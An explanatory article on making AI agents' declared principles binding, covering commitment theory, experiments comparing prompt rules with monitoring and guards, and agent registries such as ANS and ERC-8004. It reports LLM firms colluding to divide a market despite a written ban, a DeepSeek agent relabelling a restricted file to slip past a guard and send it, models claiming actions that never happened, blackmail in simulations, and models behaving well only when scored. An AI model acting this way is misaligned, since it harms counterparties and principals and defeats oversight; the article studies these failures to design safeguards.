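# Commitment devices and credentials for AI agents: how declared principles are made binding

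## What it means to bind an AI agent to its declared principles

Commitment devices for AI agents are mechanisms that prevent or penalise breaches of the principles declared by an agent or the people who run it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools or services to take actions, such as booking a flight or paying an invoice, with little step-by-step human direction. Organisations now use agents for office work and customer service, and these agents increasingly deal with other organisations' agents. Many come with a statement of how they will behave. Such a statement is easy to write and does not enforce itself, so engineers, economists and lawyers have proposed ways to back it up: registration requirements, signed credentials, hardware reports on what software is running, certification by auditors, access controls, deposits, contracts and legal liability. Most of these ideas come from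 banking, web security and contract law.

### Agents, instances and the people behind them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model with two layers of software around it. The large language model, a system that produces text in reply to text, does the planning. A harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input, in a loop that runs until the task ends. A scaffold gives the model access to tools, memory and other services. The same model can therefore be used in many different agents, and sellers have quite different reasons to care about the conduct of an agent with a company card than about one that uses a calendar to arrange meetings.

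An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context and user. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare instances to the processes on a computer, where one program may run many times with different data each time. Two instances of the same agent can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, or because an attacker has hijacked one with text planted on a web page.

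The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs an agent, and the principal is the one it acts for. They are often the same, as when someone runs an agent on a home computer to do their own shopping. A counterparty is a person, online service or other agent that deals with the agent and must decide whether to trust it.

Declared principles differ mainly in who writes them and who gets to read them. In a constitution, a developer sets out values and rules for a model, usually to guide its training. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation, and counterparties normally never see it. Operators also publish policies on their websites, and an agent may make a pledge to a particular service, for example by accepting its terms when it signs up. The counterparty who most needs a rule may therefore have no access to it, or may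 be reading a document whose author has no part in the transaction.

A software firm might run a purchasing agent for small businesses, including a bakery, with a public profile that reads: "I will not spend more than $200 without approval, I will not share customer data, and I will deal honestly with sellers." A payment service can easily check the spending limit automatically by comparing the price with $200 and looking for a record of approval, once someone has decided whether delivery counts and whether two $150 orders on the same afternoon are one purchase. The promise about customer data is harder to check, because a filter will catch a card number but may well pass a message that mentions a wedding cake for the family at the end of Mill Lane. Honesty is the hardest to check. If the agent tells a flour merchant that another supplier has offered a lower price, the payment record won't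 show whether that is true, false or out of date.

The three rules also protect different people. The limit protects the bakery, the data rule protects its customers, and the honesty rule protects sellers, whose interests conflict with the bakery's in a negotiation.

### From a declaration to a commitment

A commitment creates a debt, whereas a declaration describes how someone intends to act. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from older research on communication between software agents, which writes a commitment as c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. A debtor x owes a creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless the release ρ ends the debt. For the spending limit, the creditor is the bakery, the condition is a price above $200, the action is to obtain approval, and the window closes at payment. The debtor is harder to name,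 since the law does not treat an AI agent as a person who can owe anything.

The bakery can release its agent from the bakery's own spending limit, but it has no right to release the agent from honesty towards the flour merchant. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), which tested language models in a simulated workplace chat, suggests that they handle this distinction badly. Smaller models still kept a promise after the person it was owed to had released them from it, while larger models, and models set to reason at length, dropped promises when anyone directly told them they could. The channels and replies were scripted, so the rates in a real office could differ.

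Tang and colleagues call a promise empty when nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. For example, a chatbot may write "I will remind you tomorrow" when it will not run again until the user sends a message. They tested four small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 293 requests for actions like this reminder. When the models had no tools and no information about their own runtime, 45.9% of their replies promised something impossible or claimed an action that had not happened. A frontier model failed in 4.4% of its replies, but it also judged the replies, including its own. When a suitable tool was available, every model sometimes promised an action without making the tool call needed to arrange it. The purchasing agent's promise to seek approval is also empty if its harness gives it no way to ask.

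Someone who can keep a promise still needs a reason to keep it. In the classic treatment, *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and announces that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more could gain him at most $4,000, so the announcement is now true, and he need only show the seller the bet. The device works because the seller can see it and the buyer cannot undo it. Schelling also points out that the seller can defeat it by offering the third party a modest sum to call off the bet.

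His next example is closer to software. A board of directors authorizes a buying agent to pay up to $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for months. The limit holds because nobody can change it in time. The bakery's owner, by contrast, can lift a $200 limit from her phone in ten seconds. That limit still serves its purpose of protecting her, but a seller would be foolish to treat it as final.

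Schelling's bargainers limit their own options to get a better price. Most declared principles are closer to what he calls a promise, a commitment made to the other party, which is necessary "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat". Law textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation, and Schelling explains that a firm nobody can sue cannot borrow, sign a contract or do business with someone it might harm. People made such arrangements long before corporations existed. Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that ancient enemies exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass.

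Some commitment devices are already in everyday use. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, so neither side has to act first and trust the other to follow through. In an assurance contract, each person's pledge takes effect only if enough others pledge too, which is how the crowdfunding site Kickstarter works. Chan and colleagues list escrow, assurance contracts and legal contracts as devices that agents could use through existing services or in forms built for agents. They warn that an agent that has misread its user's wishes can bind the user to something the user never wanted.

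### Five links

To be binding, a declaration needs a rule that makes clear what counts as a breach, an identity the rule applies to, a way to detect a breach, a consequence, and someone who bears the consequence. If any one of these is missing, the others have little effect.

Schelling illustrates the need for clarity with a case from 1950, when the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies and less to the rest. The plan was not believable because the agency had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had gained or lost. "I will deal honestly with sellers" has the same defect. Schelling's remedy is to tie the rule to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones. The software firm could declare that the agent will never cite a competing offer without a dated copy on file.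 That rule can be checked, but it is much narrower than honesty, and an agent could follow it and still mislead sellers in other ways.

Identity matters because a bad record hurts only a party that cannot discard it by taking a new identity. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities, whether to outvote others or to escape its own record. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded the streaming service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to play it. They propose tying agents to people or companies, as a licence plate ties a car to its registered owner. A trusted intermediary can keep the person's or company's name private and reveal it only when someone has a claim to pursue.

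Often nobody can observe the conduct a rule governs, so it has to be judged by something that can be observed. A man who sells his vote in a secret ballot cannot prove how he voted, so the buyer may have to pay him according to who wins the election. Employers pay commission on sales because they cannot measure effort. The flour merchant might likewise judge the purchasing agent by how many sellers complain about it, though sellers complain about hard bargaining and late payment as well as dishonesty.

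Penalties for breaking a declared principle range from a lost deposit to expulsion from a marketplace. To deter cheating, the penalty times the chance of detection has to exceed the gain, but a larger penalty is not always more effective. If a marketplace's only sanction is expulsion, an operator that brings in a tenth of its trade may doubt that the marketplace will ever use it. Schelling recommends small penalties for small breaches, because the enforcer can impose them without much harm to itself, and imposing the first few makes the threat of later ones credible.

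For a commitment to bind, somebody must also bear the loss when it is broken. Schelling argues that a contractor with no assets to pay damages cannot make a convincing promise, however sincere he is. An AI agent is in that position by default, because any money taken from its account belongs to whoever funded it. If the funder is a shell company with no other assets, the sanction reaches no one beyond it.

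Mechanisms that block a breach in advance need fewer of these links. If the payment service refuses a $201 order without approval, there is no breach to detect or punish. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes this approach furthest. It requires each tool call to carry a mathematical proof that the signed contract still holds, and a call without a correct proof does not run. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the tools and the surrounding world, but not on the agent's good character. The paper's design specifies who answers for those assumptions, since someone must still bear the loss if one of them is wrong.

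### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Most of the later mechanisms use three cryptographic tools to connect statements with identities. One is the hash, a short string that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. If the formula is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. If the software firm publishes the hash of its system prompt today and produces the prompt in a dispute next year, anyone can check that the text is the same. Tang and colleagues record each judgment with the hash of the prompt version behind it. The hash does not show that the agent was running on that prompt.

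A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, which anyone can check using the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. The text may still be false, and anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures.

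The reader still needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation the reader already trusts, that the key belongs to a particular name. Browsers rely on such certificates for every secure (HTTPS) website. The padlock means that a shopper's connection leads to the domain in the address bar, but it doesn't guarantee that the shop will deliver.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for relying on an agent's ID, meaning an identifier together with the information attached to it. The ID must arrive unaltered, it must come from its claimed author, it must belong to the instance the counterparty is dealing with, and the counterparty must trust the author. Encrypted connections guard against alteration, and signatures guard against forgery. An attacker can still attach somebody else's genuine ID to his own agent,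 so the ID must also be securely tied to the agent's actual messages. Cryptography doesn't give the counterparty a reason to trust the author, and even an honest author can be wrong. People use "attestation" both for a signed promise about oneself and for a hardware-signed report on what software is running, which obscures some of these differences.

### What the commitment binds

"This agent will deal honestly" could refer to the model, to one instance, to the agent as configured, or to the operator.

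The model is a poor candidate for the part of an agent to bind to declared principles. Developers replace models often, sometimes under an unchanged product name, and don't always update the documents. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, which describes the model's properties and risks. They propose that a system's identifier change whenever someone changes or fine-tunes the underlying model (trains it further on new data). Even if the model stays the same, much of what it can do depends on the tools and instructions around it.

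Instances, by contrast, are specific enough to investigate, but they are disposable, and banning one does little to stop an operator who can start another in a second. An instance can also split in two when a user regenerates a reply and continues from both versions. *IDs for AI Systems* would give each resulting instance its own ID with a link to their common ancestor, though a user can evade the link by pasting the old conversation into a new session. If the bakery's owner approved one $300 purchase just before the split, both instances have that approval in their context. The bakery may then pay twice unless something outside the instances records that the approval has been used.

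The flour merchant deals with the configured agent, meaning a given model with a given prompt, tools and limits. Hashes can identify its software and prompt, and tests can examine its behaviour, but these checks can become outdated. *Conditional Recall* (2025) reviews schemes in which software agents gain each other's trust by opening their source code to inspection, and observes that the owner may modify the code afterwards. On a strict reading, every change produces a new agent that has made no promises, so each routine update would void the purchasing agent's declaration.

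Only the operator persists through all this, and usually only the operator (or the principal, where the law holds them responsible) has assets to lose. Operators can also defeat devices that exist only in the software. Chan and colleagues point out that if a commitment depends on changes to an agent's weights, the numbers set during training, the user can shut the agent down. It therefore makes sense to describe the configured agent but bind the operator. The software firm identifies the version in use, promises that whatever runs under that ID will keep the three rules, and takes responsibility if an update breaks them.

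## What written principles achieve without enforcement

The simplest way to give an agent principles is to write them into its prompt. The software firm could put its three rules in the purchasing agent's system prompt. At every step, the model would then receive one long text containing the rules, the owner's request, a price list, the flour merchant's messages and any notes it had made earlier, and it would produce its next message or action from the whole text. The rules have some influence because developers train models to follow instructions. But no other program checks the output against the rules, so if the model orders $240 of flour without approval, the harness places the order.

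Two experiments from 2026 compared written rules of this kind with rules enforced by a program, and their conclusions seem opposite at first. In both, the fullest written rule is called a constitution, although it was only put in the prompt and no model was trained on it.

### A ban on dividing the market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of two firms competing in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the total quantity determines the price. Each firm can make up to 100 units a round across two products. The researchers prompt each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and show it prices, quantities, profits and market shares from up to 30 past rounds. After each round, the model writes plans and lessons that it reads before the next. The firms cannot message each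 other.

The firms can still collude by dividing the market, each making one product and leaving the other to its rival. Lin and colleagues, whose 2024 experiment this one replicates, set each product's price at $100 minus half the number of units sold. In one setting, each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and each firm's cheaper product was its rival's more expensive one. Two firms competing independently would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earn about $1,444 a round. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither firm can earn more by changing only its own quantities. If each instead made 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, each would earn $1,800, and buyers would pay $70 a unit instead of about $63.

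Some firms received no rule, while others were given a notice in their prompt that prohibited coordinating quantities, specialising in one product while ceding another, and restricting output to raise prices. It also instructed each firm to choose the quantities that maximise its own profit. The notice warned that the firm's decisions "may be monitored", but there were no consequences for ignoring it.

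A third group operated under monitoring and sanctions. One program checked the market data for signs of collusion, such as high concentration, heavy specialisation and quantities that moved together, and another applied a published scale of penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit for the round (at least $200), and finally a temporary suspension. Two clean rounds could earn it relief. The programs never changed the quantities a firm chose, so they could work only by deterrence. On the figures above, dividing the market gains each firm about $356 a round and the lowest fine is $630, so a fine imposed about 56% of the time would cancel the gain.

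The experimenters scored each run by measuring how concentrated each product's sales were (the sum of the firms' squared market shares) and how unevenly each firm split its output between the two products. They compared both numbers with the Nash equilibrium and combined them into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two, which made six pairings. Each pairing had 15 runs in every condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

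| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs at tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Concentration above Nash level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above Nash level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban lowered the mean tier by 0.08, less than a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. Sanctions lowered it by 1.28 compared with no rule and by 1.20 compared with the ban, both more than a standard deviation. All six pairings colluded less under sanctions. Under the ban, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. *Sticky Collusion* (2026), a later experiment on how collusion persists, calls the prompt-only rule unreliable.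 That description fits these numbers better than the original paper's conclusion that such prohibitions "do not bind under optimisation pressure".

Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it suspended firms 12 times. It warned or penalised at least one firm in 81 runs, and the first warning or penalty came around the fifth round on average. Even so, about a quarter of the runs ended at tier 3 or 4.

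The gap between 3.02 and 1.82 does not measure the effect of enforcement alone, because the sanctioned firms also received better instructions. Every round, they got a notice with their status and advice to "diversify across commodities", a step that lowers the tier. No group received these notices without the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tuned the penalties in pilot runs but used a single fixed text for the ban.

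The tier can miss collusion. Two firms that each made 30 units of both products would keep prices at the $70 monopoly level and still score 0, because neither would specialise. The detector also checked for quantities that stayed suspiciously similar, so it might have caught them. Profits fell by 16% under sanctions, which suggests that competition did increase, though fines may account for some of the fall.

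### A ban on sending files outside

Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, reports a case where a written rule worked as well as the best enforcement. An agent at one organisation, Alpha, needs a specialist to work on a restricted file. It can use a specialist inside Alpha or a better one at another organisation, Beta. Alpha's rule forbids sending the file to Beta unless someone approves the transfer or the file's terms allow the agent to sanitise it first. The outside specialist is worth 10 points, or 9 with approval. The inside specialist is worth 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, and lower values create more pressure to break the rule. The agent can take at most six actions, and an ordinary program, not a model, decides which actions take effect and which break the rule.

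The 96 scenarios cover six kinds of office work and four levels of pressure. In some, the agent loses nothing by following the rule, and in others it faces a direct temptation to break it. Others contain a trap in which summarising or relabelling the file may change its displayed permission to "allowed", although the original restriction still holds. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2 each went through every scenario under six conditions, for a total of 2,304 episodes, or 384 per condition.

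Three conditions used only text. A concise prompt stated the rule. A constitutional prompt added that summarising, translating, redacting or relabelling a file does not lift the restriction, and specified what the agent should do instead. A provenance prompt combined a detailed rule with the file's original permission. Two other conditions used guards, which are programs that block forbidden actions and then let the agent try something else. The local guard checked the permission currently displayed on the file, while the provenance guard checked the original restriction and any genuine approval given since.

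| | Forbidden transfers | Reduction (percentage points) | Tasks completed within the rule | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 of 384 | – | 86.5% | 7.514 |
| Concise prompt | 27 | 4.95 | 90.9% | 7.367 |
| Constitutional prompt | 0 | 11.98 | 95.1% | 6.244 |
| Provenance prompt | 7 | 10.16 | 93.5% | 6.762 |
| Local guard | 22 | 6.25 | 93.2% | 7.081 |
| Provenance guard | 0 | 11.98 | 95.6% | 6.781 |

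Because 46 out of 384 is 11.98%, any condition with no forbidden transfers has a reduction of 11.98 percentage points. The constitution and the provenance guard tie at this maximum, though with 384 episodes the true rate of forbidden transfers under either could still be as high as about 1%. No agent attempted a forbidden transfer under the constitution, whereas agents made attempts in 51 episodes under the provenance guard. The guard stopped them all, and in 44 of those episodes the agent went on to finish the task legitimately.

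The constitution did slightly worse than the provenance guard in a separate set of 1,152 episodes, which described the same tasks in three different ways. The forbidden-transfer rate was 25.0% with no rule, 1.7% with the constitution and 0% with the provenance guard. The two tied again on three more expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B, in scenarios chosen for strong conflict, where the rate was 40.3% without a rule and zero with either the constitution or the guard.

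The local guard did worse than two of the three prompts. All 22 of its failures occurred in the relabelling trap, 18 with DeepSeek V3.2 and four with Mistral. In one episode, DeepSeek found that the guard blocked the transfer, relabelled the file so that its displayed permission changed, and then sent it, though nobody had told it to look for a loophole. The constitution included an explicit warning about relabelling, while the local guard's instructions specified which permission the guard would check, so the result doesn't show that text works better than code. Abdullah X therefore treats the six conditions as complete packages and doesn't rank prompts and guards in general.

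Mean utility fell by 17% under the constitution, 10% under the provenance guard and 2% under the concise prompt. The utility score includes small deductions for steps such as asking for approval, but with at most six actions these cannot exceed 0.18 points, and utility fell by 1.27 points under the constitution. Most of that loss must therefore come from agents settling for less valuable outcomes. A likely cause is the constitution's sentence "If a compliant internal route is available, use it". Under the highest pressure, an agent that follows this sentence uses a specialist worth 2 points when it could have asked for approval and earned 9. Better wording might have prevented much of the loss. Some of the utility in the ungoverned condition presumably came from forbidden transfers, and no operator should count losing that portion as a loss.

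Another part of the study shows that a few words can change agents' conduct for better or worse. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and a program capped each request at 30. When the experimenters told the agents about the cap, some that needed less began to ask for exactly 30. Among agents told to serve their own principal, such requests rose from none to 7 out of 256, and among those told to maximise everyone's welfare, they rose from 2 to 16. Adding one sentence that told agents to treat 30 as a ceiling and request only what they needed brought both figures to zero.

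### Why the results differ

One experiment found that a particular ban failed in a particular market, and the other found that a particular constitution worked in an office task, so the results do not contradict each other. But an operator needs to know why the results differed to judge which case its own agent resembles.

The choice of models may explain part of the difference. The two experiments tested no models in common, and neither included the most capable systems of 2026. The most closely related models behaved differently. The market ban barely affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose mean tier went from 2.80 to 2.73, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sent no forbidden files under the constitution. The office experiment also limited each output to 512 tokens (a token is roughly a short word) and switched off DeepSeek's reasoning mode, whereas some of the market models could reason at length about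 where the profit lay. Still, the constitution worked on seven models from six developers, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Written rules can also work in market games. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a pricing game in which researchers told agents to avoid collusion without saying how. Prices fell to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of production and below the Nash equilibrium, so the agents competed harder than self-interest required. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a written warning to DeepSeek-V3.1 agents lowered prices but left them above the Nash level, while deducting expected damages from the firms' payoffs brought prices close to it.

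The content of the rules seems to matter more. The office constitution names an act that the agent can recognise before it acts, and offers a permitted alternative. In the pricing game, too, an agent told not to collude has an obvious way to comply, which is to lower its price. The Cournot ban is much harder to apply. A firm that competes honestly also makes more of its cheaper product, 47 units against 27 in the example, and the notice doesn't specify when this becomes forbidden specialisation. The firm is then instructed to maximise profit, which it can do by dividing the market. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the Cournot firms a concrete rule, such as making at least 20 units of each product, without fines or status notices, which neither experiment did.

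The two experiments also differed in pressure. An office agent that asked for approval gave up one point in ten. A Cournot firm that refused to divide the market gave up about a fifth of its profit, and it saw the results each round and wrote itself lessons from them. In the office experiment, forbidden transfers without a rule rose from 0% at the lowest pressure level to 20.8% at the highest, an average of 6.5 percentage points per level. The concise prompt reduced this increase by only 2.2 points per level, which could be chance, while the constitution eliminated it. A more detailed rule thus offset the added pressure, at least over this range. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found, using GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that urgency could keep sellers' prices coordinated even under regulatory oversight.

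Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a theoretical companion to the market experiment with the same main title, expected written rules to be overridden. They propose that goals a model acquires in training override its safety training, which in turn overrides its prompt. They cite simulations in which models chose blackmail while acknowledging that it broke their instructions. The market experiment gives this theory little support, however, because the profit goal that overrode the ban was also written in the firms' prompt.

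The way outcomes were measured also made it harder for the ban to succeed in the market. A forbidden transfer is one act by one agent, whereas the collusion tier is based on what two firms produce together, using the figure for the more specialised firm. If the ban changed only one firm's conduct, the tier might hardly change.

I therefore read the evidence as suggesting that the wording of a rule matters most and how much the agent gives up by obeying it comes second, though the importance of each depends on the model. The purchasing agent's spending limit resembles the office rule because it concerns a single recognisable act and asking the owner for approval takes little effort. "I will deal honestly with sellers" is closer to the Cournot ban, especially if the prompt also tells the agent to get the lowest price.

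### Whether a model can treat a rule as absolute

Some critics doubt that better wording could ever be enough. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that norms cannot govern a system built by optimisation. On this account, a system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as non-negotiable and be able to stop when it is about to cross one. Developers commonly train language models by having people rank answers, turning the rankings into a single score and adjusting the model to score higher. Under a single score, the system can trade anything for enough of something else. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. A prohibited act is then only a low-scoring option, and the system moves to the next best option rather than stopping because the act is forbidden.

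The Cournot firms behaved much as this argument would predict, and the office agents' behavior was also consistent with it. The office agents never attempted a forbidden transfer under the constitution, but breaking the rule would have earned them only one point more than the 9 available with approval. Any agent that needed a gain of more than one point to break the rule would therefore have complied. Sarma also holds that a good imitation of a rule-follower would behave exactly like one in ordinary conditions. If so, the office results don't count against the thesis, but neither experiment can do much to confirm it, because a system with an absolute rule acts the same as one that would break the rule for a very large gain until such a gain is available.

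The argument's weakest step is its inference from how developers train a model to how the trained model works. The score guides training, but when the finished model runs, it calculates which words are likely to come next and does not calculate a reward. Training on one score could produce a model that never sends restricted files, whatever the benefit, if never sending them scored best throughout training. Sarma replies that users can talk models out of their refusals with cleverly written prompts. They can, but the failure of particular models' refusals does not show that every trained rule must fail.

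A second reply is that optimisation may not need exchange rates at all. Under a lexicographic order, a system compares options on safety first and uses reward only to break ties, so no amount of reward can make up for any loss of safety. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) works out when an optimising system needs such an order instead of a single number. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes a similar approach in which frontier models first discard actions that violate a constraint and then choose among the rest.

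Sarma anticipates this reply and answers that such a system still needs a threshold at which safety counts as good enough, and at that threshold safety can be traded for other goals. Experiments partly support this. *LexiSafe* (2026) trained controllers in simulation to avoid crashes first, respect speed limits second and earn reward last. When the researchers instead combined all three goals into one score with a small weight on crashes, the controller often broke the crash limit to earn more reward. The ordered version stayed within its limits, but it counted as safe at any measured cost below 1, not only at zero. An earlier method, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), promises a safe controller only at the end of training.

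Thresholds for acceptable risk are hard to avoid, because almost every action carries some risk. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which proposes ranking moral instructions in the system prompt strictly above users' requests, points out that a literal "do not kill" would forbid driving, since driving always involves some chance of killing someone. People accept such risks, and we do not usually conclude that they are incapable of following rules, so tolerating a small risk should not disqualify a machine from having norms either.

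The argument is also only about the model, while a counterparty deals with the whole agent. Sarma accepts that an external filter can block forbidden outputs, but calls this management from outside rather than self-government. The provenance guard in the office experiment did the two things Sarma requires of a norm-governed system, although it did them from outside the model. It responded to a breach of the rule rather than to a low score, and it stopped the action directly. The guard's location made no practical difference to Alpha, whose file stayed where it was.

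In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) make a more modest claim that is harder to refute. They argue that a trained model's scored behaviour can never establish that it follows a rule unconditionally, even if it does. An episode is scored if the model's conduct in it affects training, an evaluation or a decision about deployment. Suppose one model always keeps messages confidential, and another does so only when it estimates that the episode is scored. If the two behave identically in every scored episode, they receive identical scores, so training cannot favour one over the other. Secret tests don't solve this, because a test whose results someone uses is also a scored episode.

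This argument still holds when the rule is in the prompt. A model may treat the text as an authority or as a clue to what will earn a good score, and training determines which, again using only scored behaviour. Both experiments scored every episode. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which the best model distinguished test transcripts from real use with a score of 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5 and a simple human baseline reached 0.92. Even with another thousand episodes of the same kind, Alpha could not rule out that the office agents would have sent the file if nobody had been looking, though none of this is evidence that they would have.

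The proposed remedy is to make violations impossible instead of relying on the model to avoid them. This suits Alpha's file and the bakery's spending limit. It helps much less with the promise to deal honestly with sellers, which is harder to check. For that promise, the software firm still depends heavily on the wording of its prompt.

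## Registration gates: conditions for entry

The flour merchant cannot read the purchasing agent's prompt, but it can choose to sell only through a marketplace that admits agents on conditions and expels those that break them. At the marketplace's registration gate, the agent or its operator must enrol, and usually accept rules, before the agent may enter. A gate can supply the identity that a binding declaration needs, and the threat of expulsion can supply a consequence for breaking it. Most gates built for AI agents so far only establish an identity, and some barely establish one.

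### From application to removal

The Agent Name Service (ANS) has an unusually detailed registration procedure. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an Internet-Draft, or working document, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and an individual draft is its author's proposal, not an adopted standard. This one will expire after six months, on 15 October 2026, unless a new version replaces it.

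To register its purchasing agent, the software firm would apply to a registration authority, the organisation that runs the gate. The application must include a domain name, a version number, at least one web address where others can reach the agent, and a request for a certificate. A description of what the agent does is optional, and the authority doesn't test the agent.

The next step links the agent to whoever controls the domain. The authority asks the firm to place a particular value in the domain's records or on its website, which only the domain's controller can do. This provides little evidence of who the controller is. Courtney and colleagues open with a payment agent about to wire $50,000 to an impostor who has registered a look-alike domain and obtained a genuine certificate for it. The impostor could also pass the minimum ANS check, because he controls the look-alike domain.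 The payment agent would need evidence that ANS makes optional, such as a certificate whose issuer has checked the organisation's identity, or a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for companies.

A marketplace normally presents its rules at registration and records who accepted which version. It must trust that the person accepting has authority to do so for the firm and that the agent will follow the rules. ANS does not require any promise about conduct. The authority checks only the domain and whether any linked description files match the hashes in the application. The firm can attach a security audit, but the authority leaves others to judge how well the firm manages its agent and how the agent behaves.

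If the checks succeed, the firm receives two certificates, one for the domain and one for this version of the agent, whose name might be ans://v1.0.0.buyer.example.com. The authority also enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record that only grows. The log's operator combines the hashes of all entries into a single signed hash, so anyone who kept an earlier signed hash can detect a later change to an old entry. The log therefore shows what the firm declared and when, whether or not the declaration was true.

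The firm must register a new version whenever it changes the agent's software, and the authority repeats the domain check at each registration and renewal. The authority relies on the firm to report these changes. A monitoring service compares the agent's public records and description with the log, but it does not check the software that is running, so a firm could replace the model without registering a new version and the records would still match. Courtney and colleagues describe this problem in their introduction and leave proof of the running software to future work. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, was less careful when it announced on 23 June that it intended to launch ANS. It claimed that users could verify whether an agent's "code and operational history remain authentic and unchanged".

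ANS removes an agent when it retires, when its domain passes to a new operator, or when the domain check keeps failing. The target is for a revoked certificate to show as invalid within five minutes. These grounds for removal all concern identity, so a marketplace that wants to expel dishonest agents needs its own procedure for hearing complaints and deciding whom to believe.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) now has a steering committee and software that developers can run. Its home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still labels the specifications as drafts, gives no number of registered agents, and includes the warning that "Applications still decide what a peer may do." GoDaddy, a domain-name seller whose staff helped write the draft, gives every agent in its registry an "ANS-verified" badge, according to TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?* A merchant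 could easily mistake the badge for a judgement on the agent's honesty.

### A registry open to anyone

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for agent registries that have no registration authority. The registries are kept on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and are designed for agents with no prior reason to trust each other. An Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it. A Reputation Registry collects ratings from clients, and a Validation Registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work. ERC-8004 was still a draft in October, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payments between agents. The standard's programs have nevertheless run on the Ethereum blockchain since 29 January 2026.

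Anyone who pays the transaction fee can register an agent under the ERC-8004 standard, and nobody vets the application. The original text left users to check that an agent's listed domain belonged to it. A developer in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, objected that the identity does not cover the language model, on which the agent's behaviour depends. A later text, *ERC 8004*, treats the identity as a token that its owner can transfer. An operator could therefore build a good record and sell the identity to someone who intends to abuse it.

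Registrations are plentiful. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities across 26 blockchains on 3 August, 62% of them on BNB Smart Chain. Only 20,922, or about 5%, advertised a service through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, looked more closely at 173,473 registrations made on three chains by 13 May. A valid registration file that declared at least one service existed for 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. On Ethereum, 53% had never supplied a link to a file at all. (The two counts don't form a growth series, because Jin and colleagues found fewer identities on Ethereum and Base in August than Xiong and colleagues had in May.)

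Nearly half of the Ethereum identities came from 446 batch transactions, one of which created 182. The number of registrations is therefore a poor guide to the number of working agents or of people behind them. Such concentration isn't necessarily a sign of fraud. For example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

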